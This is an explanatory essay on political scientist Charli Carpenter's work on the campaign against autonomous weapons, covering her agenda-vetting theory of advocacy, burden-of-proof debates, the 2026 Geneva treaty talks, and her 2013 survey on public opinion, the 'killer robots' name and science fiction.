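# Charli Carpenter on the campaign against killer robots and public opinion on autonomous weapons

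## Who is Charli Carpenter, and what has she argued about autonomous weapons?

Charli Carpenter is a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who studies the laws of war, the protection of civilians, and the activists and organisations that press governments for new humanitarian rules. Part of her work is on autonomous weapons, or "killer robots", which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. She was writing about them by 2008. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty banning such weapons, launched in London in April 2013. Carpenter surveyed Americans about the weapons that year, and she has since interviewed the campaigners and presented her findings at a United Nations meeting.

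### Civilians and neglected causes

UMass Amherst's faculty page on Charli Carpenter lists a doctorate from the University of Oregon. By November 2005 she was an assistant professor at the University of Pittsburgh's Graduate School of Public and International Affairs, where she led a study of children born of wartime rape and exploitation. According to the University of Pittsburgh's press release *Pitt Professor*, her team held four focus groups with staff of major humanitarian agencies and asked whether existing child protection programmes reached these children. The aid workers knew that the children faced stigma, exclusion, neglect and, in some cases, infanticide, but almost none could name an effort aimed at the children's particular needs or show that broader programmes met them. Some feared that singling the children out would make the stigma worse. Carpenter's report contrasted the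 agencies' response to these children with the attention they gave to child soldiers and AIDS orphans.

The question of why one group of children becomes a cause and another does not also applies to other issues. From 2007 to 2010, the National Science Foundation funded Carpenter to study why the human rights network adopted some issues and not others. She examined advocacy websites and surveyed and interviewed advocates. In her book *'Lost' Causes* (2014), she looks for the answer in the choices of a few central organisations, and the movement against autonomous weapons is one of her cases.

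Gender is a recurring subject in her work on civilians. She wrote in 2003 about humanitarian evacuations in the Balkans and in 2006 about violence against civilian men and boys. Two decades later she returned to the subject in Ukraine, where the law stops civilian men from leaving during the war with Russia. By then she was directing the Human Security Lab, which she founded at Amherst in 2020 with the political economist Kevin Young and the psychologist Bernhard Leidner. UMass Amherst's *Promoting Human Security Around the World* describes the lab's survey of Afghan civilians, which drew 26,000 responses over three months of 2022, though only a little over 3,000 people completed the long questionnaire. Respondents could explain their answers in their own words, and trained students looked for patterns in the replies. Carpenter had used much the same method in her survey on autonomous weapons.

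The lab's work on disarmament has dealt with nuclear weapons. UMass Amherst's *Human Security Lab to Expand Disarmament Research* (2023) announced a small grant for research on how the treaty banning nuclear weapons affects American attitudes to their use. A larger grant, of $80,000, pays for a study of how active-duty troops and veterans judge the usefulness and lawfulness of the American arsenal, according to UMass Amherst's *Human Security Lab Wins Grant to Study Military Views on Nuclear Weapons*. Most opinion research on nuclear weapons covers only the general public. Carpenter has long been interested in what soldiers think, and their views also matter for autonomous weapons, since people who favour these weapons often say they want to keep soldiers safe.

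### What makes a weapon autonomous

A person picks the target and fires the weapons of a remotely piloted drone such as the Predator, possibly from another continent, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon. That person is "in the loop", which means the weapon cannot strike until a human approves. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can strike by itself while somebody supervises and can call it off. Some defensive guns on warships already have an automatic mode of this kind, with an override switch, for when more missiles come in than a crew can handle. A fully autonomous weapon would not need a supervisor. Human Rights Watch (2019) defines such weapons as those that would select and attack targets without human intervention.

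When Carpenter posted an extract from her 2013 essay on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, a reader objected that autonomous weapons were not a separate category that could be banned. The reader argued that almost every modern weapon does something on its own between the press of the button and the impact, and that a Predator drone has less autonomy than a guided missile and is less automated than many aircraft with pilots aboard. Carpenter accepted much of this. She agreed that autonomy is a continuum, and pointed out that "fully autonomous" could mean either that the weapon no longer needs a human's consent to fire or that a human can no longer veto the computer's decision. A ship's gun in automatic mode fires without consent, but a human can still veto it, so a treaty based on consent would cover the gun and a treaty based on the veto would not.

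The same reader complained that the debate confused drones with autonomous weapons, and Carpenter agreed completely. She replied that her essay was not about drones and that campaigners were among those who unhelpfully confused the two. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants only to ensure that humans continue to make the decision to kill, while a separate movement opposes armed drones on different legal grounds.

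A few organisations have done most to put that demand before governments, or have the standing to do so. Human Rights Watch, an international human rights group based in New York, published a report against the weapons, *Losing Humanity*, in November 2012 and was coordinating the campaign in 2019. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in Geneva, has a special role as guardian of the laws of war, and governments listen to its legal opinions. Worried scientists and scholars formed the much smaller International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. One of its founders, Peter Asaro, is also a spokesperson for the campaign, according to Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020). Article 36, a British disarmament group named after the treaty provision that obliges states to review new weapons, has urged diplomats to focus on what counts as "meaningful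 human control".

### The argument of "Beware the Killer Robots"

Carpenter published "Beware the Killer Robots" in *Foreign Affairs* in 2013, soon after the campaign's launch. The essay begins with both sides' claims. Campaigners said that the machines would lack the awareness of their surroundings that the laws of war require, make wars easier to start, and leave nobody accountable for mistakes. Defenders of the weapons replied that robots would protect troops and might commit fewer war crimes than people do. Some roboticists had argued for years that robots might commit fewer war crimes because they do not panic or take revenge.

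Carpenter concluded that both camps "have more speculation than facts on their side". She saw a worse difficulty in applying the laws of war to a weapon that no army has yet used. These laws require an attacker to tell combatants from civilians (discrimination) and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain (proportionality). Judging a weapon by these rules means weighing the harm it does to civilians against its military use, and an unused weapon has no record of either. Earlier campaigns had this problem to a lesser degree. Opponents of landmines, for example, could point to the people whom mines had already maimed.

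Carpenter argued that the dispute was shifting to two other questions because the usual test could not settle it. The first was whether governments must show that a new technology meets humanitarian standards or critics must show that it does not. The second was moral: whether it would still be wrong to leave a life-or-death decision to a machine if autonomous weapons one day proved useful and lawful. The campaign held that governments bear the burden of proof and that delegating such decisions is wrong in itself. Those whom Carpenter called techno-optimists rejected both claims.

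Carpenter conceded that these are partly questions of value, but said a social scientist can still investigate them by looking at which principles states have accepted in the past. On that measure, she found the cautious side "on firmer ground" in both disputes. Her claim is about precedent, so someone who thinks states accepted bad principles could agree with it and still favour the weapons.

In an earlier Duck of Minerva post, *Robot Soldiers v. Autonomous Weapons* (2008), Carpenter observed that the burden of proof depends on whether one regards the machine as a weapon or a soldier. If it is a weapon, Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to determine whether the new weapon is compatible with international law. It fails if by its nature it cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, or if nobody can control its effects after its release.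 Its designers must prove that it meets these requirements. If the machine is more like a soldier, the standard is lower. Soldiers must try to spare civilians, but the law does not expect them to succeed every time, and nobody objects to soldiers on the ground that their commanders cannot fully control them. The makers of a "robot soldier" would probably need to show only that it did better than a human.

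The choice of words therefore matters, because the defenders' favourite comparison, between the robot and a frightened or vengeful infantryman, assumes the lower standard. In 2008 Carpenter was still undecided about a precautionary principle against the weapons, writing "if indeed one is warranted". In 2013 she thought the precedents favoured one.

On the moral question, she looked to the Martens Clause, a passage in the laws of war that refers to the laws of humanity and the public conscience where no specific rule applies. In *How scared are people of "killer robots" and why does it matter?*, the longer openDemocracy article that accompanied the essay, she cited the clause as a reason to find out what the public thinks and reported that most Americans in her survey opposed the weapons.

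### The case that ban advocates bear the burden

Not everyone agrees with Carpenter about the burden of proof. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, a 2024 essay by an opponent of a ban, divides it between the two sides. Those who want the weapons must show that they can comply with the laws of war. The essay argues that no army should deploy a weapon model that has not passed rigorous tests under realistic conditions, and that many designs will probably fail, particularly those that rely on machine learning. Carpenter would have little to object to in this standard, since it is more or less what she took Article 36 to require.

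Many advocates of a ban hold that no autonomous weapon could ever comply with the law. A single counterexample defeats that claim, and the essay offers an uncrewed fighter that attacks only enemy aircraft, inside airspace closed to civilian traffic. Everyone aboard those aircraft is a lawful target, so the machine has no civilians to confuse with combatants, and a crew in flight can surrender only by bailing out. The example does defeat the claim, but it is a very convenient one because the commanders have cleared the civilians away beforehand. It doesn't show that a machine could lawfully pick out a combatant in a crowded street.

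On this view, the ban's supporters must prove all the remaining objections. The rules on discrimination and proportionality already allow for military necessity, so an army cannot use necessity as an excuse for breaking them. Objections about human dignity or the risk of more frequent wars include no such allowance, so they must be weighed against a government's duty to defend its citizens. Anyone who asks Ukraine, Taiwan or South Korea to give up a potentially decisive weapon is asking them to run a serious risk, and must give them a reason that is as weighty and as widely accepted as national defence and that people also apply to other weapons.

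*Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* argues that the usual objections to autonomous weapons do not meet this standard. It accepts that weapons that could threaten nuclear deterrent forces are a real worry, but only some types would do so, and that does not justify banning them all. Terrorists and dictators already ignore the law and would ignore a new treaty too. On dignity, it holds that an attack that respects the laws of war already gives enemy combatants all the respect that war allows, and that nobody has said precisely what further duty the machine would breach.

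Much of this is persuasive, but the appeal to national defence works only if the weapons bring a large military advantage. The author assumes that they will, while admitting that their value "remains somewhat speculative". Carpenter complained about just this sort of claim in 2013. If critics may not base a ban on harms that nobody has observed, it is odd to let defenders rely on equally unobserved benefits.

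Carpenter's argument also has a gap. A precedent that requires governments to prove a weapon lawful before they use it supports strict review of each weapon, and might support a moratorium during testing. It does not justify a treaty banning the whole class, including autonomous fighter aircraft in empty skies. For that, the campaign needs its moral claim that machines should not decide to kill even where they would do so lawfully. That claim depends largely on the Martens Clause and on how much the public conscience should count in law.

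### Scholar, observer and consultant

For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), her article on science fiction and the movement against killer robots, Carpenter interviewed leading advocates and took part in key campaign events as an observer. She also attended the May 2014 expert talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva as a consultant to Article 36, one of the organisations involved in the campaign, and presented her survey at a side event. Governments held the talks under the Convention on Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms.

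In her account of the meeting for the political science site Good Authority, Carpenter wrote that her goal as a social scientist was not to take a position on the value of the Martens Clause. She argued that, to the extent that the clause is relevant, researchers can and should measure the public conscience instead of guessing at it. This position is coherent, but it fits less well with what she had written on Duck of Minerva during the week of the talks. There she described herself as "joining global civil society" in reminding governments of the clause, which is hard to do without implying that the clause should count. She also called the moment exciting for disarmament advocates.

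Her past clients include the State Department and the Department of Defense as well as the United Nations and human rights groups, according to the *Contributors* page of the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*. She was open about her work for Article 36, and she had publicly criticised campaigners over drones. Still, the campaign found her useful. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Beware the Killer Robots*, a notice on its website about the *Foreign Affairs* essay, presents her poll as confirming public concern. The polling company YouGov ran the survey, so her sympathies could hardly have changed how many people chose each answer. They could more easily have affected her own decisions, such as how to word the questions and how to sort a thousand people's explanations into categories.

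## How did a cause that large organisations had dismissed become a global campaign?

In 2009 senior staff at the main humanitarian disarmament organisations were bemused by questions about autonomous weapons. They pointed out that civilians in war zones faced far more serious threats and that no army had these weapons yet. "You don't need a norm for science fiction," one of them said. In spring 2011 no non-governmental organisation had the subject formally on its agenda. Yet the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched outside Parliament in London in April 2013, and 29 organisations had joined by mid-May. Carpenter begins *'Lost' Causes* with this reversal, and she posted those pages on Duck of Minerva when she finished the manuscript.

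### Agenda-vetting

Students of advocacy have often credited new humanitarian rules to norm entrepreneurs, the people or small groups who try to persuade others to accept a new rule of conduct. Carpenter thinks they are necessary but rarely enough. A roboticist who worries about armed robots can write articles and give interviews, but has little access to the diplomats who draft treaties. A few organisations do have that access, and they have so many ties to other advocates that when they adopt a proposal, smaller organisations take it seriously and follow. For the laws of war, these hubs include Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Their staff receive many more proposals than they have money or time for, and the ones they decline seldom get much further, however hard their proponents work.

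Carpenter calls this power agenda-vetting. She had developed the idea in a 2011 article, *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, building on the political scientist Clifford Bob's work on how human rights organisations choose their causes. Her main change was to argue that a big organisation's influence comes from its position among the others, rather than from being rich, expert or respected, so the same organisation at the edge of the network would have much less of it. She also thinks that position affects which causes hubs choose. Their staff consider a proposal's merits, their own mandate and the political climate, but also who is bringing the proposal, which organisations already work on neighbouring issues, and which other causes it will become associated with.

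Another of Carpenter's cases was the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a Washington organisation that wanted armies to compensate civilians whom they harmed in lawful operations. Powerful organisations were wary. According to *Researcher explores relative prominence of global policy issues*, a report in the student newspaper The Observer on a lecture Carpenter gave in 2015, the campaign did better after its leaders presented it as civilian protection and changed its goals significantly. This presentation connected the cause to work that the hubs already did, although the civilians' injuries were no worse than before. Because the goals also changed, the case can't show how much of the improvement came from the new associations and how much from the new goals.

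To study the wider pattern, Carpenter and her team coded which issues 18 advocacy networks paid attention to online. She concluded that some issues got no attention partly because of the power of a few organisations. The harm an issue causes is a poor guide to the attention it gets. HIV/AIDS became a global cause, while pneumonia got limited attention. Campaigners took up autonomous weapons, which had hurt nobody, and largely passed over depleted uranium munitions, which critics had long accused of damaging the health of thousands.

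*Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), which Carpenter wrote with Sirin Duygulu, Alexander Montgomery and Anna Rapp, reports focus groups in which practitioners discussed how central organisations select issues. They named five sets of factors: the qualities of the entrepreneur, the qualities of the organisation that might adopt the issue, the broader political context, the nature of the issue, and relations within the network. When judging particular candidate issues, they mentioned the last two much more consistently than the others. This is decent support for Carpenter's emphasis on network relations, because practitioners have little reason to exaggerate how much they watch one another. But it also suggests that the nature of the issue matters, and the reasons people give in focus groups may differ from the reasons they act on.

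### From the first warnings to the launch

Carpenter gives different dates for the first warnings. In the opening of the book, she writes that academics have been raising concern since 2004. In *The Politics of Advocacy*, a summary for a wider audience in World Politics Review, she gives the same year but credits the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which must be a slip because the committee did not exist until 2009. In Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), she dates the first concerns to 2009 and the committee, but then quotes one of its founders, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, telling reporters in 2008 that he could see no way for autonomous robots to tell combatants from civilians. Later in the article, she places the scientists' first warnings six years before the campaign's launch, which makes it 2007.

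The dates can be reconciled. The earliest academic concern goes back to 2004, scientists were warning the public by about 2007, and in 2009 they had an organisation that could ask for help. In 2007, newspapers were already using *The Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica* to report on military robots, and Carpenter started to follow the case. The starting date matters for her argument. She counts from 2004 when she says the large organisations ignored the issue for "over seven years". If the count starts in 2009, when the scientists had a committee that could approach those organisations, Human Rights Watch took up the issue in about three years, which is less surprising because it also had landmines and cluster bombs to deal with.

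The disarmament campaigners refused the committee's request because they worried that people would dismiss the issue as science fiction or accuse them of stirring up Hollywood-style fears. In Carpenter's account, the first sign of a shift was a keynote speech on emerging technologies towards the end of 2011, in which the Red Cross president acknowledged that fully autonomous weapons raised ethical issues but did not call for a ban. Article 36 was the first non-governmental organisation to call for one, in a 2012 statement titled *Ban Autonomous Armed Robots*. The statement linked the new weapons to existing ones that go off when a sensor detects a target, and argued that weapons triggered by their victims can rarely distinguish soldiers from civilians.

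Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity* in November 2012 and also called for a ban. Within a month, Carpenter writes, nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign. Thirty organisations sent people to a conference in London in April 2013, just before the campaign's public launch. In May 2014, delegates from 87 countries discussed the weapons in Geneva and heard from 17 lawyers, roboticists and ethicists.

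### Do hubs explain the timing?

The sequence fits the theory well in one respect. The scientists' committee lobbied for years without success, and the organisations came in together only when Human Rights Watch did. Their reasons for refusing still applied in 2012, when the weapons were still undeployed and still sounded like science fiction, so the nature of the issue can't by itself explain why they changed their minds.

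According to *When stigmatization does not work* (Solovyeva and Hynek, 2023), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots formed in October 2012, a month before *Losing Humanity*, the Human Rights Watch report that is supposed to have drawn the others in. Human Rights Watch's decision to take part may still have been decisive, with the report as its announcement. Carpenter's two summaries differ about the Red Cross. In the opening of her book, the change begins with the speech by the Red Cross president, while in World Politics Review she omits the speech and attributes the change entirely to Human Rights Watch. If it is unclear which hub tipped the network, it is hard to say whether a hub must call for a ban to tip one or need only treat the subject as respectable.

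A larger problem is that the theory explains why others followed Human Rights Watch better than it explains why Human Rights Watch took up the cause. In 2013 a reader of Duck of Minerva suggested two other explanations to Carpenter: the public had recently become aware of drone attacks, and the successful end of the campaign against cluster munitions had freed people and money for something new.

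Drone deaths probably helped, but they can't be the whole cause. If public anger over drone strikes had driven the organisations, they would probably have campaigned against drones, and Carpenter asks why they preferred a weapon the public had barely heard of. She told the reader that it mattered how people linked the two issues, and that each had ties to a different community of advocates. That answer is reasonable, though it implies that drones played a real part.

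The second alternative is harder to set aside. Some scholars explain the membership, targets and timing of such campaigns by the long-standing professional ties between individual campaigners and organisations, and by their competition to control issues and advance professionally. Some of the people who had campaigned for the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions did join the new cause. Thomas Nash, one of the three writers of Article 36's statement, had coordinated the coalition against cluster munitions. On this view, Human Rights Watch was less a gatekeeper than one employer among several in a small profession that needed its next project. This is still a theory about networks, but in it the best-connected organisations don't decide which causes become campaigns.

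A third possible explanation, and the one the campaigners themselves give, is that they were responding to real weapons programmes that took humans further and further out of targeting. This technical progress made the cause easier to defend, but it was too gradual to account for a turn between the spring of 2011 and the autumn of 2012. Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles for hours until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it, was in service long before 2009, and so were automatic defensive guns on ships. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons came too late to have prompted the report *Losing Humanity*, since both appeared in November 2012.

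Carpenter does not claim that hubs explain everything. She told the reader, "My argument is not that network effects always trump all the other explanations," and added that many of the factors he had raised did matter. In a 2015 lecture reported by The Observer, she again said that network effects matter "alongside other factors". This makes her theory more believable but harder to refute, since almost any cause can be described as a relation between issues. The Red Cross speech, the drone debate and the free time after the work on cluster munitions all came within a few years, so this campaign alone cannot show how much network effects mattered compared with other factors.

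### Science fiction as obstacle and tool

Scholars of international relations had often asserted that popular culture shapes policy, but Carpenter complained that they rarely checked this by observing anyone. She tried to do so in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* by interviewing leading advocates and observing campaign events. She was interested in what scholars call constitutive effects, which a film has when it supplies the ideas and images through which people understand a subject, whether or not it makes them like or dislike that subject.

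At first science fiction worked against the cause, since it was the main reason the campaigners gave for refusing the robot committee. They were still nervous when they changed their minds, and the earliest statement by a non-governmental organisation on autonomous weapons includes a defensive line about people who "may dismiss" them as science fiction. But by then the press was using the films regardless of what the campaigners did, and they decided to adopt the popular name, "killer robots". Marc Garlasco, a veteran of humanitarian disarmament, explained the decision to Carpenter with a lesson from Tyrion Lannister, a character in *Game of Thrones*: "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor." He thought it best to mention science fiction, get it out of the way and move on to the real world.

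The campaigners spoke differently to different audiences. They used "killer robots" in press releases because ordinary people would understand it. They talked to governments and military lawyers about fully autonomous weapons, proportionality and meaningful human control. Their logo showed gears and crosshairs, and their mascot was a friendly unarmed robot called David Wreckham. Mary Wareham, the coordinator, said they had told readers in their first press release that they were not talking about the Terminator. Editors usually chose the pictures of murderous androids that appeared above campaigners' newspaper articles, and some of the writers were dismayed.

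Carpenter reports in Good Authority that no campaigner mentioned *Robocop* or *The Terminator* when arguing on the floor at Geneva in May 2014. Those who brought up science fiction either opposed the campaign or claimed to be neutral. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who favours the weapons, accused the coalition of relying on "pathos" and "hype". Nils Melzer, of the Geneva Center for Security Policy, opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised an objective view. Carpenter attended as a consultant to Article 36, so she was a sympathetic witness, but her account is specific enough that others who were there could dispute it.

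Carpenter slightly overstates the campaign's restraint, since campaigners were evidently willing to use a film when it gave them a chance to make their case. The bibliography of her 2016 article lists two pieces that Wareham published in 2014, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" on the campaign's website and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots" for Human Rights Watch.

*Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* describes how well-known films later helped start conversations with people who would never ask about target discrimination. References to films also became a means of bargaining, because whoever could make the other side look hysterical or naive gained an advantage in the argument over what was realistic. They also eased relations among campaigners and diplomats, who could share a joke about robots before disagreeing about treaty language. Films could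 do all this without changing anyone's opinion of the weapons. Carpenter's survey tested separately whether they changed opinions.

### Did the alarm hold the campaign back?

Solovyeva and Hynek, of Charles University in Prague, think the name "killer robots" badly hurt the campaign. By their count, the campaign brought in almost 200 organisations and more than twenty Nobel Peace laureates in its first decade without winning a treaty. Governments had agreed to ban landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers in much less time. The two scholars do not dispute the campaign's ethical goals. Securitisation is the process by which people persuade others to treat something as an urgent threat, and they argue that the campaign "over-securitised" the weapons by gathering an ever broader set of supporters and deepening their sense of danger, neither of which brought a ban closer.

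Solovyeva and Hynek argue that autonomous weapons are too complicated for this treatment. Everybody knows what a landmine is, but they need two scales to define an autonomous weapon, one for how much of an attack the machine carries out alone and one for whether it follows a script or adapts to what it finds. A landmine kills without anyone's approval but follows a very simple script. The Harpy chooses its own target within an area that people have set, but it hunts radars, not human beings. Only a machine that selects and attacks people by adapting to its surroundings belongs fully in their category. The term "killer robots" obscures these distinctions by evoking films, and it lets opponents dismiss the whole demand. They acknowledge that the campaign's later definition, which describes sensors determining the exact target, time and place of an attack, is much closer to real weapons.

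The 2014 meeting supports part of this argument, since Arkin and Melzer did what the critics would predict, but it does not show that the campaign's language prevented a treaty. Willing governments negotiated the agreements on landmines and cluster munitions on their own, outside the UN forum where every state has a veto, and Russia and the United States joined neither agreement. Talks on autonomous weapons have stayed in that forum. The strongest armies also want these weapons for the future, whereas many governments were ready to do without landmines. Either difference could explain the slower progress, and Solovyeva and Hynek would need to identify a government that turned against a treaty because of the campaign's language. Without the alarming name, the campaign might also have had trouble getting governments to hold talks at all.

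They recommend a calmer debate among experts, aimed at the minimum that everyone can accept. In November 2026, diplomats in Geneva came close to seeking agreement on such a minimum.

### Where the treaty talks stand

The talks that began in 2014 reached a review conference of the Convention on Conventional Weapons in the week ending 21 November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations. The convention works by consensus, so in practice any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement.

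*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed in its last days. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and he is open about whom he blames. Early in the week a clear majority backed negotiations on a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening "consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the draft referred to a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to define. During the night this was reduced to "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning delegates saw a version that kept "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and an hour and a half later they were gone. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would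 be legally binding.

They have until 2028 to do it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" while acknowledging that it could also be seen as falling short. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The majority had made repeated concessions to find wording that everyone could accept, and Russia still refused to negotiate, which suggests that milder language from the campaigners would not have been enough either.

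*'Lost' Causes* is consistent with this outcome as an account of how issues reach the agenda. Carpenter claimed that causes seldom lead to international rules without a hub's backing, not that this backing guarantees them. Human Rights Watch brought thirty organisations to London, and the campaign has helped to keep governments talking for more than a decade, but even a hub has no vote in Geneva. The Red Cross has continued to press the issue. Three days after the conference, Mirjana Spoljaric (2026) insisted in *ICRC president*, a statement to the UN Security Council, that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of war beyond human control.

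The old objection that autonomous weapons are science fiction is now much weaker. Activists told ABC News that armed drones able to strike targets independently have already been used in a few conflicts, though not yet widely. Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it elsewhere, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. A willing majority could probably write one fairly quickly that way, and Russia and the United States could decline to join.

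## What did her 2013 survey find, and did films or the name "killer robots" shape the answers?

Carpenter surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons within weeks of the campaign's launch in London, when most of them had probably never heard of the campaign. She placed two questions on an omnibus survey, which carries questions from several clients at once. YouGov put her questions to 1,000 people between 10 and 12 May 2013, matching respondents on sex, age, race, income, region, education, political leanings and other characteristics. The margin of error was 3.6 percentage points.

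### What Americans answered

Carpenter's results sheet, *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons*, gives both questions in full. In the weapons question, she explained that a person controls a drone remotely, but that several countries are developing robotic weapons that can pick targets and fire with no human in the loop. She then asked respondents how they felt about the trend toward using completely autonomous weapons in war. In the campaign question, she told them that some non-profit groups wanted a global treaty requiring a human to take part in every decision to kill, and asked whether they would support such a campaign.

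| Answer | Trend toward autonomous weapons | Campaign for a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly in favour | 10% | 33% |
| Somewhat in favour | 16% | 20% |
| Somewhat opposed | 16% | 9% |
| Strongly opposed | 39% | 10% |
| Not sure | 18% | 28% |

In all, 55% opposed the weapons and 26% favoured them, while 53% supported the campaign and 19% opposed it. Nearly four times as many people strongly opposed the weapons as strongly favoured them. Carpenter gave respondents no reason to want the weapons, such as protecting troops, and she described the treaty by its most appealing feature. Given that description, it is a little surprising that 28% had no opinion on the campaign.

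She argued in openDemocracy that the figures may understate opposition, because many respondents who answered "not sure" leaned toward caution when they explained their answers. That may be true, but they chose "not sure" even though "somewhat oppose" was also an option.

Opposition crossed party lines. It was strongest on the far left and the far right, according to Carpenter's first report of the results on Duck of Minerva, and higher among well-educated and well-informed people. Men were slightly more likely than women to oppose the weapons, but women weren't necessarily more supportive, since they more often said they knew too little to hold a strong opinion. Serving personnel, veterans and people with relatives in the military opposed the weapons more than the general public did, and active-duty troops opposed them most.

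The active-duty result needs to be read with great care. Well under 1% of American adults serve on active duty, so a representative sample of 1,000 would include fewer than ten of them, and two or three different answers would change the percentage a lot. The finding about veterans and military families is safer because there are far more of them. Carpenter told her readers that she was new to survey research and invited feedback.

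### Did the name frighten people?

Shortly before the campaign's launch, Gregory McNeal, a writer at *Forbes*, accused Human Rights Watch of using "scare tactics" centred on the "killer robots" meme. Carpenter replied on Duck of Minerva that the accusation makes sense only if people fear the weapons more when they hear that name. She had tested this in the survey by varying the wording. In the weapons question, half the respondents read about "robotic weapons" and half about "lethal robots". In the campaign question, half read about a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons and half about the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The wording made almost no difference to the answers, and any difference was within the survey's margin of error.

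A test of this size could easily have missed a four- or five-point increase in opposition caused by the name. By a rough calculation that is not Carpenter's, chance alone can produce a gap of about 6 percentage points between two groups of 500 when about 55% of people are opposed (1.96 × √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 500) ≈ 0.06). The survey's stated margin of error is 3.6 points, wider than the 3.1 that a simple random sample of 1,000 would give, and adjusting for that raises the 6 points to about 7.

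The contrast between the wordings was also weak. The question about the weapons themselves never used the words "killer robots". Its harsher version said "lethal robots", and everyone had already read an opening sentence describing "robotic weapons". "Killer robots" appeared only in the name of the campaign, where it might have made the weapons more frightening or made the campaigners look silly. A reader of Duck of Minerva suggested that the name would bring *The Terminator* to mind and help opponents belittle the issue. Carpenter answered that she had wanted to test both possibilities and had found little effect either way. But if some people reacted one way and some the other, the effects would have cancelled out in the average. Her later statement that Americans are "equally horrified" by the weapons under either name is stronger than her test can support.

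However, these findings give little support to McNeal's accusation that campaigners had manufactured public concern. Opposition was about as high among people who read the drier wording, so the majority against the weapons did not depend on the name "killer robots", and showing this was enough for Carpenter to answer the charge.

### Did films?

YouGov also asked respondents which blockbuster films they had seen, including *The Terminator*. Half answered this before the weapons question and half after it, so comparing the two groups could show priming, in which an earlier question changes the answer to a later one. In 2014 Carpenter reported in Good Authority that neither having seen the films nor being asked about them first had a significant effect on support for the weapons.

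Four years later she qualified this in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), a paper written with her Amherst colleague Kevin Young for *International Studies Quarterly*, which they also summarised for Good Authority. They again found that the name had no effect, even after adjusting statistically for other influences, and that asking about films first had no effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first.

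Young and Carpenter almost certainly reanalyzed the 2013 answers. They describe a sample of 1,000 Americans, the same split in the order of the film questions and the same test of the name, and they mention "an earlier exploratory analysis". Their agreement with the 2014 report therefore does not independently confirm it. The new result came from looking at how much science fiction people had seen. Carpenter had written in 2014 that Americans were equally horrified whether or not they had seen *The Terminator*, but that comparison can miss an effect that exists only among devoted fans.

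The result about fans is open to doubt. People choose how much science fiction they watch, and those who watch a great deal may differ from everyone else in ways that no statistical adjustment removes. Respondents did not choose the order of the questions, so the priming effect is better evidence that films had some influence. But it depends on the heaviest viewers in a sample of 1,000, divided again by question order, and researchers who examine small groups after finding no overall effect will sometimes find a pattern by chance. The result needs to be tested on a new and larger sample.

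Neither analysis could have detected an influence that reached everyone. If decades of films have taught the whole country to imagine armed robots as murderous, people who never saw *The Terminator* have picked up the idea from newspapers, jokes and friends. They would then answer much as its viewers do, and reminding people of the title would change little. So the survey is good evidence against the claim that a film or a slogan easily pushes people into opposition, but it cannot show what Americans would think of these weapons if Hollywood had never made a film about them.

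Fiction seems to matter much more when researchers ask people about it directly. Ingvild Bode and Shimona Mohan surveyed 510 people in India through YouGov for a chapter in Bächle and Bareis's collection *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). They described four kinds of story about AI in war and asked respondents which had most influenced their thinking. The most common answer was stories of dominance, at 35%, followed by stories of a machine uprising, at 25%. Only 5% said that none had influenced them.

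Many respondents named Indian films, such as *Robot* (2010), in which the hero builds a humanoid to replace Indian soldiers and a rival scientist makes it malicious. A few mentioned the *Mahabharata*, an ancient epic with a divine discus that can find its own target and return to its owner. An earlier survey by Bode and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, covered France, India, Japan and the United States. They found that the stories told in English-language popular culture were familiar in all four countries, with some variations, and that India and Japan also had distinct ones.

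These results do not contradict Young and Carpenter, because people are poor judges of what has shaped their opinions, and a question that lists four stories encourages them to pick one. A story can also influence people without frightening them. The hero of *Robot* wants to spare soldiers and their families the harm of war, and many real supporters of autonomous weapons say they want the same.

### Polls since 2013

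The market research company Ipsos later asked a similar question in 23 countries in January 2017, 26 in December 2018 and 28 in December 2020. It found 56%, 61% and then 62% opposed to the use of autonomous weapons. In 2020, 21% were in favour and 17% were unsure. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the 2018 and 2020 rounds. Ipsos was open about what the weapons do and did not argue against them, but in 2018 it began by telling respondents that the United Nations was reviewing their "strategic, legal and moral implications", which hints that there is something to worry about.

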